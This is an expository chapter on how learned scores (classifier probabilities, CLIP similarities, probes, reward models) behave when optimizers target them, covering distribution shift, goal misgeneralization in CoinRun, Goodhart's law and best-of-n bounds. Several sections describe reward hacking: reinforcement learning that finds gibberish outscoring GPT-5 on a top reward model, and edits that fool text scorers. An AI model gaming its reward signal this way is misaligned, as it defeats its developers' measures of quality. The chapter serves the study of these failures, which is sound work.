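# Robustness of Learned Representations Used as Objectives

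## Learned representations and how they become objectives

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph, into numbers through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the constants in those steps, called weights, by adjusting them a little at a time until the network does well on a large collection of examples. A learned representation is the set of numbers inside the trained network that encode the input, or a score computed from those numbers. Engineers first used such scores to describe inputs, for example by estimating whether a photograph shows a cat or which of two answers a person would prefer. They now also use them as objectives, which means that a second process, the optimizer, searches for whatever makes the score as high as possible. Robustness here means that the score keeps measuring the same thing as the optimizer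 raises it.

### Activations and embeddings

A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters a network as 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. The network processes them in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. The results are that layer's activations.

Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, write a learned representation as z = f(x), where x is the input, f is the network (or the part of it called the encoder) and z is the list of features it outputs. They describe the aim as a compact and structured representation of the data. When z has a fixed length and is used to compare inputs, it is usually called an embedding. An embedding of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space. Training places inputs that are alike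 in some useful way near each other in that space, without anyone deciding in advance what each dimension stands for.

Whatever the last layer encodes about a photograph was already in the pixels. Alain and Bengio (2016) illustrate this in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* with a picture of a lion beside the same file printed as raw code. Both contain the same information, but a person could recognize the lion in time to escape only from the picture. Later layers put information into a form that a very simple calculation can use to produce scores.

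### Reading a score from a network

The oldest kind of score is a classifier's probability. The last layer produces one number per class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If a photograph gets 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "car", the probability of "cat" is about 0.87. The three probabilities always add up to one, even if the photograph shows a teapot.

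Image-text models don't need a fixed list of classes. The best known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and both map their inputs into the same embedding space. CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity between the embeddings in the N true pairs and lowers it in the N² − N false pairings. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposed. A photograph's score for "cat" is the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the words "a photo of a cat", an example from the textbook *Generative Models* (2026). The caption's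 embedding replaces a classifier's last-layer weights.

Alain and Bengio introduced the probe, a small classifier that predicts one concept from a network's internal activations. The probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the activations of some layer. Training adjusts only W and b and leaves the network unchanged. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers and insist that the measurement must never influence the model.

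For qualities that resist labeling, such as the helpfulness of an answer, engineers train a reward model, a network that scores outputs on the basis of human or AI judgments. People find it hard to give an answer 7.3 points and much easier to say which of two answers is better, so the training data consist of comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard construction. It starts from a language model (a network that writes text piece by piece), takes the activations at the end of the text, and adds a small linear layer that turns them into a single number r. The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j:

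P(i preferred to j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

A one-point lead means an answer has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead means it has an 88% chance. Training minimizes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs, which raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the other. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because only differences count. A reward of 5 therefore has meaning only in comparison with the rewards of other outputs, and the comparisons in the training data cover only the kinds of outputs that people were shown.

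### From measuring to optimizing

Suppose someone uses a scorer for "cat", built in any of these ways, to sort a folder of 10,000 photographs, and then looks through the top of the list. A fox may rank fortieth, but this does little harm. Every candidate is a real photograph, and the scorer was probably trained on similar images.

Filtering of this kind is routine at far larger scale. *LAION-5B* (2022), which introduced a public dataset of captioned web images, computed CLIP's cosine similarity between each image and its caption and discarded English pairs below 0.28. A pair could therefore pass as a match while scoring far below the maximum of 1, and the filtering did not depend on what, if anything, would score 0.9.

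Now suppose the owner wants the most cat-like image possible and uses a computer to find the input that scores highest. The scorer is the same, but the candidates now include every possible image of this size. With 256 brightness levels per color, the number of such images has more than 360,000 digits, and almost none of them resemble anything a camera would record.

Both uses of a cat score have precedents. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network on unlabeled frames from YouTube videos and studied a unit that responded to cat faces. They found the test images that activated the unit most, and they also computed an input from scratch to maximize the unit's output. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of such methods, also distinguishes searching existing images from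 synthesizing an image by optimization.

The true objective is what the designers want to increase. Here it might be whether a person would recognize a cat in the image. The proxy is the measurable score that the optimizer increases instead. Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. OpenAI's post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the usual reason for using a proxy. Judging how helpful or accurate an answer is requires careful human checking, which costs too much to repeat for every output, so a reward model predicts the result of the check. The post sets aside the further problem that human preferences can themselves fail to capture what people care about.

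Probes, which are tools for measuring what a model represents, have also been used as training objectives. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read from a language model's activations whether it had properly corrected a doubtful factual claim, then used the readings as the reward for further training. They did this because a probe is far cheaper to run than a large model that checks each claim with a web search. But a probe's reading is no longer a reliable measure once the model is rewarded for it, because the model can raise the reading either by correcting claims properly or in some other way that the probe scores highly.

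### Four kinds of search

Optimizers differ in how they produce candidates, and so in which inputs they can reach.

The simplest method is best-of-n sampling. An image generator draws n pictures, the scorer rates them, and the user receives the highest-rated one. The generator's weights stay the same. According to Lambert, chat services use related techniques in their expensive "Pro" tiers, which use extra computation on one query. Best-of-n can return only pictures that the generator could have produced without it, though with a large n the selected picture may be one that the generator would produce very rarely.

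Gradient ascent on the input changes the pixels directly, without a generator. Because the network is differentiable, a computer can calculate for every pixel at once whether brightening it slightly would raise or lower the score. It shifts each pixel a little in the direction that raises the score, then repeats the process hundreds of times. The search can start from a photograph or from random noise, and without an added constraint, the result may not look like a photograph. Le and colleagues set a fixed limit on the overall size of the input.

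Reinforcement learning changes the weights of the model that produces the outputs. This model is called the policy, and in the cat example it is the image generator. The generator draws some pictures, the scorer rates them, and an update makes the well-rated ones more likely next time. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this procedure for image generators, with a reward model that first learns from comparisons and then stays fixed while the generator moves toward higher reward. Small shifts accumulate over many rounds, so the generator may end up often producing images that it would hardly ever have drawn at the start. Every later user gets the altered generator, whereas best-of-n affects one picture at a time.

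The fourth kind, planning through a learned model of the world, searches over actions. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a version for a robot arm. An encoder turns the camera's current view and a photograph of the desired result into embeddings. A second network, the predictor, estimates the embedding of the view after a given sequence of movements. The planner searches for the sequence whose predicted embedding is closest to the goal's. It samples many sequences at random, keeps the best few, samples again around those, and after several rounds takes an average. The robot carries out only the first movement, then takes a new image and plans again. A camera on wheels could find cats this way, by choosing the route whose predicted view scores highest. Planning adds a second source of error, because the planner scores a predicted view instead of a real image. A route can score highest because it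 leads to a cat, because it leads to something that the scorer mistakes for one, or because the predictor is wrong about where it leads.

### How far a search has moved

To compare a light search with a heavy one, researchers usually ask how much it has changed the distribution of outputs. The standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new distribution P and a starting distribution Q it is

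KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a generator asked for a pet draws a cat half the time and a dog half the time, and after some training on the cat score it draws cats 90% of the time. Counting only which animal appears, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. It would be zero if nothing had changed, and log 2, about 0.69, if the generator drew only cats. The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a true distance, although researchers often call it one. Swapping P and Q in this example gives 0.51.

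The all-cats case follows a rule in OpenAI's post. If a search amounts to drawing samples until one falls into a chosen subset, its KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that subset's probability. For a kind of image that turns up once in a thousand samples, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. Best-of-n roughly takes the top 1/n of the distribution, so its divergence should be about log n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound slightly below this, log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for the best of 16 images. Reaching 10 nats would take an n of around 60,000, which is why OpenAI regards best-of-n as a way to apply only a little optimization and reinforcement learning as the way to apply more.

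KL divergence also helps limit how far training moves a model from the original. According to Lambert, most reinforcement learning of this kind maximizes the score minus a constant times the KL divergence from the original model. The penalty grows large when the new model gives substantial probability to outputs that the original would almost never produce.

KL divergence, as used here, is measured from the generator's starting distribution, so it doesn't measure how far the outputs are from the scorer's training distribution. That distribution is the range of inputs, with their relative frequencies, from which the scorer's training examples came. A generator of cartoons may be far from the photographs a scorer was trained on before any optimization begins. Two searches can also move the same number of nats from the generator in different ways, one toward sharper pictures of cats and the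 other toward a texture that happens to raise the score.

Developers normally test a scorer on examples that they held back from training but drew from the same source. If a cat scorer gets 99% of such photographs right, that justifies some trust in it for sorting photographs. An optimizer, however, looks for candidates wherever the score is high, and a high score can come from a cat or from a mistake by the scorer. The optimizer can find these mistakes without any intent to do so. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that the "adversary" may just be the routine procedure that adjusts a network's weights. Researchers already know of adversarial examples, which are inputs built to fool a network, and of overoptimization, the stage at which the proxy keeps rising while the true objective falls. How common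 such failures are, and whether anything reliably prevents them, depends on whether a score that is accurate on ordinary inputs stays accurate on the inputs the optimizer finds, which tests on held-back photographs cannot show.

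## Inputs far from the training data and inputs chosen by an optimizer

A cat scorer trained on photographs may receive a charcoal sketch because its owner has started collecting drawings, or a strange texture because an optimizer found that it scores higher than any cat. Researchers call both inputs out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. But only the texture was selected for its high score, which greatly affects how often the score will be wrong.

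### Distribution shift and selection

Distribution shift means that the data a network meets in use follow a different probability distribution from the data it trained on. Write x for the input and y for the correct label. The distribution of the pairs splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x).

The first factor is how often each input occurs. The second is how likely each label is, given the input. Either can change.

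If only P(x) changes, statisticians call the change covariate shift, where a "covariate" is an input variable. The drawings are an example, since sketches have become more common but a sketch of a cat still counts as a cat. If P(y | x) changes, the same input should get a different label. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. In a clinic, the network would see lesions before any doctor had marked them. Cancer is more common among these lesions than among the unmarked lesions in the training images, so what the network learned about a lack of ink no longer holds.

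A new camera or a new taste for drawings can change the inputs, but such changes happen independently of the scorer's mistakes. A search keeps whichever inputs score highest, so the scorer's errors help determine which ones it returns. Suppose a folder of 10,000 photographs contains 100 cats, and a scorer meant to find cats gives five of the other photographs a higher score than any cat. Someone opening photographs at random would come across one of those five about once in 2,000 tries, but the five highest-scoring photographs would all be errors. All the photographs in the folder, including those five, may be ordinary.

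Selection is a kind of covariate shift, because it changes P(x) but not P(y | x). The new P(x) depends on the scorer, so a test on any fixed set of inputs, even a varied one, can miss inputs that a search would find.

### Equal test accuracy, different behavior elsewhere

Even when no optimizer is searching for inputs, accuracy on held-back examples is weak evidence of how a network will behave on unfamiliar ones. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-back data. Nothing in the data favors one of these networks over another, so the result depends on accidents such as the random seed that sets the initial weights. The ink example is a different problem, because the most accurate network on the training distribution has to use the misleading clue, and retraining reproduces the fault. When training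 is underspecified, a sound network may be among the possible results, but nothing ensures that training will return it.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. They averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

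Any two copies gave different answers on about 16% of the ordinary test images and 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and places. Part of this gap comes from the choice of categories, since the copies differed on 24.5% of ordinary images from ObjectNet's categories. Copies of a larger model, pretrained on about 300 million images, disagreed less often, but still more on ObjectNet (25%) than on ordinary images (6%). The same problem appeared in a network that detects diabetic eye disease. Two versions of it had nearly identical calibration (how closely the predicted probabilities matched how often the disease was present) for the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different calibration for a fifth.

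A good test result for a learned objective is therefore consistent with many different scorers, which agree on ordinary inputs and disagree elsewhere. The optimizer will search for the maximum of whichever one the engineers happened to train.

### An agent that learned to go right

The same ambiguity can affect what an agent pursues. In the standard example, from 2021, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The agent starts at the left of a randomly generated level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward of 10. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

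The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, a term they adopted from Shah and colleagues, because the agent keeps its skills but its behavior serves the wrong goal. Falling into the first pit would instead be a capability failure.

Moving the coin was a covariate shift, since the levels changed but the rule for reward did not, and nobody chose the new positions to make the agent fail. The agent still picked up coins that lay on its way. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. The difference could come entirely from the standard agent being better at avoiding lava and monsters. Someone who saw only the 59% might think the agent had half learned to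 seek coins.

More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues got much better results after placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that was trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level and then went for coins wherever they were. Both fixes depended on knowing which two goals coincided in the training levels. Such goals are obvious in CoinRun but usually not with a reward model trained on hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

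### How large pretrained models cope with natural shift

Natural shift arises without anyone looking for errors, through new places, users, styles or equipment. Large models now handle much of it well. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes an image-text model from Meta, based on the same principle as CLIP, that correctly classified 85.4% of ordinary ImageNet test images, 88.2% of ObjectNet and 96.5% of a set of drawings, paintings and other renditions. The ResNet-50 copies of 2020 scored 26% on ObjectNet, though the comparison is rough because different groups ran the two tests. The Meta model also scored 92.6% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an earlier classifier got them wrong. Inputs selected because one scorer gets them wrong may be easy for a much better model.

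The same model scored lower on other datasets: 76.5% on sketches, 62.3% on Dollar Street (photographs from populations that most datasets neglect), and 41.1% on iNaturalist (2,101 finely divided categories).

High accuracy on drawings also doesn't prove that a model generalizes to unfamiliar styles, because training sets collected from the web contain many drawings. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) sorted a web dataset of about 200 million images by style and found that at least 7.9% were renditions, such as drawings. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each. A model trained on a random sample of the web data classified 39.6% of renditions correctly. One trained only on natural images classified 17.8% correctly, although it did slightly better on natural test images (39.7% against 37.0%). The relative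 drop in accuracy on renditions stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger ones. Much of the apparent robustness to inputs far from the training data may therefore come from broad training sets that already contain similar inputs.

How odd an input looks to a person is also a poor guide to how well a model will handle it. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that resampling a picture to a larger size or slightly distorting its geometry could lower accuracy by up to 34 percentage points, although the models often coped with severe noise or compression.

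In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied real prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They fine-tuned 81 language models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on prompts from particular periods, user groups or regions. Each model answered prompts from a different period, group or region, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of a model fine-tuned on matching prompts. When the prompts came from a later period, the mismatched model lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. When they came from another user group or region, it lost about 88% and won 1 or 2%. The average loss rate over all 192 settings was 73%.

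These figures may exaggerate the damage, because a loss means only that the judge preferred the other answer, by whatever margin. They also show that measured distance and damage can be only loosely related. Seegmiller and Preum compared sets of prompts with MAUVE, a similarity measure on which random samples of the same data scored 0.96. Prompts from different user groups scored 0.61 and prompts from different periods scored 0.54, so the periods were slightly further apart, but the loss rate across user groups was twice as high. One likely reason is that, in the comparisons over time, the matched model's training data covered the same early months as the mismatched model's, plus later ones, which made its advantage smaller.

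Probes have similar gaps. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that they struggle with long texts and conversations with many turns. Large models do well on natural shifts that their training data cover and unevenly on other natural shifts. Nearly all of these tests used naturally occurring inputs, not inputs found by searching for the model's errors.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

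*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, April 2026) directly compares inputs far from the training data with inputs chosen by an optimizer. The paper tests Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether reward models score good answers above bad ones. It uses 100 prompts, ranging from factual questions to story requests, with GPT-5's answer to each as the reference.

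The researchers made text that was only far from the training data by stringing together 2,048 tokens (the word pieces that language models read and write) picked uniformly at random. They made text that was also chosen by an optimizer by having a language model write responses, turning these into nonsense with a fixed rule that swapped each token for another, and training that model by reinforcement learning on the reward model's score alone, with no KL penalty. They did this with two swapping rules, one that decoded one model's token numbers with another model's vocabulary and one that shuffled a single vocabulary. Every method produced eight responses per prompt, and a response counted as a success if it outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

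| Responses | Mean score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | (reference) |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Searched gibberish, mismatched vocabularies | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Searched gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. A response from the last row repeated programming terms such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story.

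All 800 strings of random tokens correctly scored below the corresponding GPT-5 answers, so distance from the training data alone did not produce high scores. Before any training, responses with the shuffled vocabulary also scored low, averaging −18.15, and only 1.1% of them beat GPT-5. The shuffling rule stayed the same throughout, so the rise from −18.15 to 43.78 came from the optimizer's search.

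The patterns the search found were quite specific. When Zhang and colleagues cut mismatched responses from 2,048 tokens to 1,792, the average score dropped from above 30 to about 7, well below GPT-5's. The result also held for a second reward model, built on Qwen3-8B, where the two kinds of gibberish found by search succeeded 97.9% and 92.9% of the time, compared with 1% for random tokens.

Random tokens are only one kind of text far from the training data, and another kind might score high without any search. The swapping rule also pushed the writer out of ordinary language from the start, and the experiment omitted the usual KL penalty. The experiment shows that high-scoring gibberish exists and that an optimizer can find it using only the score. It does not show how often ordinary training would produce it.

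### Cases that test the distinction

Some inputs far from the training data deserve their high scores. The CLIP model trained without renditions still classified 17.8% of them correctly, far more than guessing among hundreds of categories would achieve. If an optimizer searching for cats returns an ink drawing that people recognize as a cat, the high score is correct, even though the drawing is unlike anything in the training set. The random tokens are a different kind of success, because a reward model only needs to rank such strings below real answers. A rule that rejected every distant input would discard the good drawing as well as the random tokens.

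An input can also fool a scorer while staying close to the data. Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, mapped image features in two dimensions. Photographs with tiny changes computed to fool a classifier lay almost on top of ordinary photographs, while sketches and other renditions lay far away. Judged by distance from ordinary photographs, the altered photographs would look safer than the renditions, even though they were made to cause errors.

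Something similar happens with text. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, took answers that a benchmark marks as inferior and searched for edits that would make them score higher than the better answer. Against an ordinary reward model, the search succeeded 93% of the time with simple edits such as typos and swapped words, and 99% of the time with replacement words that fit the context. By contrast, inserting a random, unrelated sentence into a good answer raised its score in only 2.3% of cases, even though any increase counted as a success. Not all of the edited answers stayed close to the originals, however. The search could run for 512 steps, and even the quickest method averaged about 49, enough to rewrite much of a short answer.

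Mild selection, such as best-of-ten, lies between the extremes. It can make any given output at most ten times as likely, so its safety depends on how often the generator already produces outputs that the scorer overrates. If the generator produces high-scoring nonsense once in a million responses, the user will see it at most once in 100,000. With the random tokens of Zhang and colleagues, keeping the best of eight raised the average score only from −3.42 to −2.33, far below GPT-5's 17.48. But about 1.1% of their shuffled-text responses beat GPT-5 even before training, so a batch of ten would contain at least one such response roughly 11% of the time if they were spread evenly over the prompts.

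Even mild selection becomes strong when it is repeated. Sivakumar and colleagues started from captions such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and had a language model propose ten changes to each, for example a new background or a second object. They discarded implausible captions, generated an image from each of the others, and used an object detector to remove images without a dragonfly. They then kept the remaining image on which a ResNet-50 had the largest error and used its caption to start the next round. Each round was best-of-ten selection at most, and there were up to three rounds. In one comparison, the average accuracy of four classifiers was 77% after the first round, 49.5% after the second and 24% after the third. Images generated from the unchanged captions lowered accuracy by no more than 1%.

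The images also became stranger with each round, so selection does not account for the whole drop. A narrower comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of selection. When six classifiers all had their largest error on a version with a hot-air balloon, three other models were 11.9 points less accurate on that version than on alternatives made from the same picture in the same round. Other models therefore partly share the errors that a search finds in one model.

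When people checked a sample of the generated images, about 16% of those that the object detector had passed did not contain the required object. A classifier can't recognize an object that is missing, so keeping the image with the largest error favors these images, and they probably make up more than 16% of those selected. Part of the measured fall in accuracy must therefore come from the detector's mistakes rather than the classifiers'.

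## How selection turns small errors into large ones

The searches described so far kept finding errors that were rare among ordinary inputs. Arithmetic explains much of this and also shows when a search should do little harm.

### Ten mistakes in a million plans

Suppose a program has to choose one of a million plans whose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A learned scorer rates all but ten of the plans exactly right. Those ten are worthless, but the scorer gives each a 2. The average error is 10 × 2 / 1,000,000, or 0.00002, and an engineer who checked 1,000 random plans would have a 99% chance of finding no error at all. But the program picks the plan with the highest score, so it always picks one of the ten worthless plans.

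A weaker search does far better. If the program draws 300 plans at random and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that the draw includes one of the ten is only 0.3%, and the chosen plan has an average true value of 0.994. With 100,000 draws, the chance is 63% and the average true value is 0.37. With a million draws, the average true value is almost zero. As the number of draws increases, the average true value first rises and then falls, although the scorer stays the same.

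The direction of the errors matters too. If the scorer had instead given ten excellent plans a 0, the program would have picked another plan that was almost as good.

A short formula covers this example and many others. Write Q for the starting distribution, P for the distribution of what the search returns, and ε for the scorer's typical error under Q (the square root of the mean squared error). The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard result in mathematics, then limits the gap between the average score of the search's outputs and their average true value:

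gap ≤ ε · √C, where C = Σ P(x) · P(x)/Q(x).

C is the factor by which the search makes its outputs more likely, averaged over those outputs. A search that returns a random member of the top 1% has a C of 100. In the example, the ten bad plans are one part in 100,000 of the total, so C is 100,000. The mean squared error is 0.00004, so ε√C is exactly 2, which is the gap between the score of 2 and the true value of 0. The example is therefore the worst case the formula allows.

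A cleverer way of using the scores can't remove this problem in general. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) consider any algorithm that draws responses from a language model and reads a reward model's scores, but never sees the true reward. They compare it with a better policy whose coverage coefficient, C, is at most some chosen number of 16 or more. They prove that for every such algorithm, there is some true reward and some reward model with typical error ε for which the algorithm falls short of the better policy by at least ¼ · ε√C. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the typical error is 0.01, and the better policy always gives one of the best one in 10,000 responses. The shortfall can then be 0.25.

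This worst-case result depends on the errors lying exactly where they do the most damage, and on the algorithm having no other information about where they lie. Huang and colleagues add that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality, so their bounds may be too pessimistic.

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, study the search for a good design, such as a protein or a material, using only a fixed set of past measurements. They bound the probability that a trained scorer ranks a clearly worse design above a nearly optimal one. The bound adds up the scorer's ranking errors on the training data, the flexibility of the model type, the uncertainty from a limited sample, and the mismatch between the training data and the comparisons that matter near the optimum. A larger sample from the same source reduces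 the sampling uncertainty but not the mismatch, which Lyu and colleagues identify as the dominant source of error.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse, and divides these effects into four kinds.

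Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people have an advantage, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when extreme values of the proxy come from conditions in which its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so the damage is greater than the measured speed would normally predict.

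Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the proxy without having the expected effect on the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by altering the register, but this does not teach them anything.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect it.

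A search against a fixed reward model can fail without any such agent. The high-scoring gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found is mainly a case of extremal Goodhart, because the reward model's scores tracked quality among ordinary answers but not among the strings the search reached.

### True value plus error

The regressional case is simple enough to solve exactly. Let V be an output's true value and X the scorer's error, so that the proxy is U = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and that V has variance 1 and X has variance s². The best prediction of V from U is then a straight line through zero, and its slope is the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U. The covariance is 1, because X is independent of V, and the variance of U is 1 + s². So

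E[V | U = u] = u / (1 + s²).

If s is 1, a high score is, on average, half true value and half error. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. The proxy's standard deviation is √2, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs has an average proxy score of about 4.6 and an average true value of about 2.3. With a million outputs, these averages rise to about 6.9 and 3.4. If s is 3, only a tenth of a high score is true value on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs has an average proxy score of about 10 and an average true value of about 1.

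The scores become more misleading as the search gets stronger, but the true value never falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the formula for normal errors with any mean and variance, and show that it holds approximately for other errors if they stay within a narrow range. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls the effect of normal errors a very weak form of Goodhart's law.

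The outcome can be different if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than a given size falls more slowly than any exponential function as that size grows. Suppose V is still normal, but X exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. The average true value of all outputs is 0. If a search keeps only the outputs whose proxy is above a threshold, their average true value is roughly as follows.

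| Proxy above | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

Light selection helps, but stronger selection loses nearly all of the gain. An output can reach a proxy value of 20 by having an ordinary true value and an error above 20, which has a probability of 1 in 8,000. It can also get there with a true value above 5 and an error above 15, but the probability of that is about 1 in 12 billion. Almost every output above the threshold therefore has a very large error and an ordinary true value.

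With normal distributions, extreme values are much rarer. The online essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic* notes that fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above the mean are at least five above it. An extreme value of V or X alone is so improbable that a high total usually comes from moderately high values of both.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent, V has a finite mean, X is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed), and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter than that of X. Then the average true value of the outputs above a threshold approaches the overall average as the threshold rises. If the tail of X is instead lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit. *On Goodhart's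 law, with an application to value alignment* finds that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy values.

One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected to the word "catastrophic", arguing that an outcome no better than no optimization isn't very bad, since that is where the designers started. The authors answered that a language model that gains nothing from its alignment training is no more aligned than the raw model, which is already a bad outcome. They also acknowledged that their model can't produce anything worse than the starting average, because it assumes that error and true value are independent. A search can do active harm only if the two are related.

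### KL divergence and best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive this formula, give every possible output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the starting distribution that scores lower. A random output is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n outputs ranks below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. Its probability density at u is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, and this is also the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability of an output with that rank. The KL divergence is the average of the factor's logarithm:

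KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n − 1) ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log u du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The last step uses the fact that the remaining integral equals −1/n. For the best of 1,000, the result is 5.9 nats.

Researchers had often treated this upper bound as the exact value. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the true divergence can be lower, because the derivation treats ranks as continuous, while real outputs are discrete and can repeat. The paper's counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. The true divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when repeated outputs are unlikely. It differs from the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output.

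For best-of-n selection, the same factor C is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. By the Cauchy-Schwarz formula, the average error of the selected output is then at most 2.9 times the scorer's typical error for the best of 16, and 22 times for the best of 1,000. If a scorer is accurate on the generator's ordinary outputs, its average error on the selected outputs therefore stays small when n is small.

A small KL divergence alone gives no such assurance. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the original policy are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the original arbitrarily close to zero. For example, in the error distribution in the table above, the probability of an error above a million is 10⁻¹⁸. A policy could copy the original except that, once in 100,000 responses, it gives one with an error that large. Its average reward would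 rise by at least 10, but its KL divergence would be only about 0.0003 nats. If the tail were light, with a probability e⁻ˣ of exceeding x, the KL divergence would be about 10 nats for the same change.

The true value hardly changes, because the new policy behaves like the original 99,999 times out of 100,000. This step requires the true value to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average of a light-tailed true value stays below a finite limit for any fixed KL divergence, and that it approaches the original policy's average as the divergence approaches zero.

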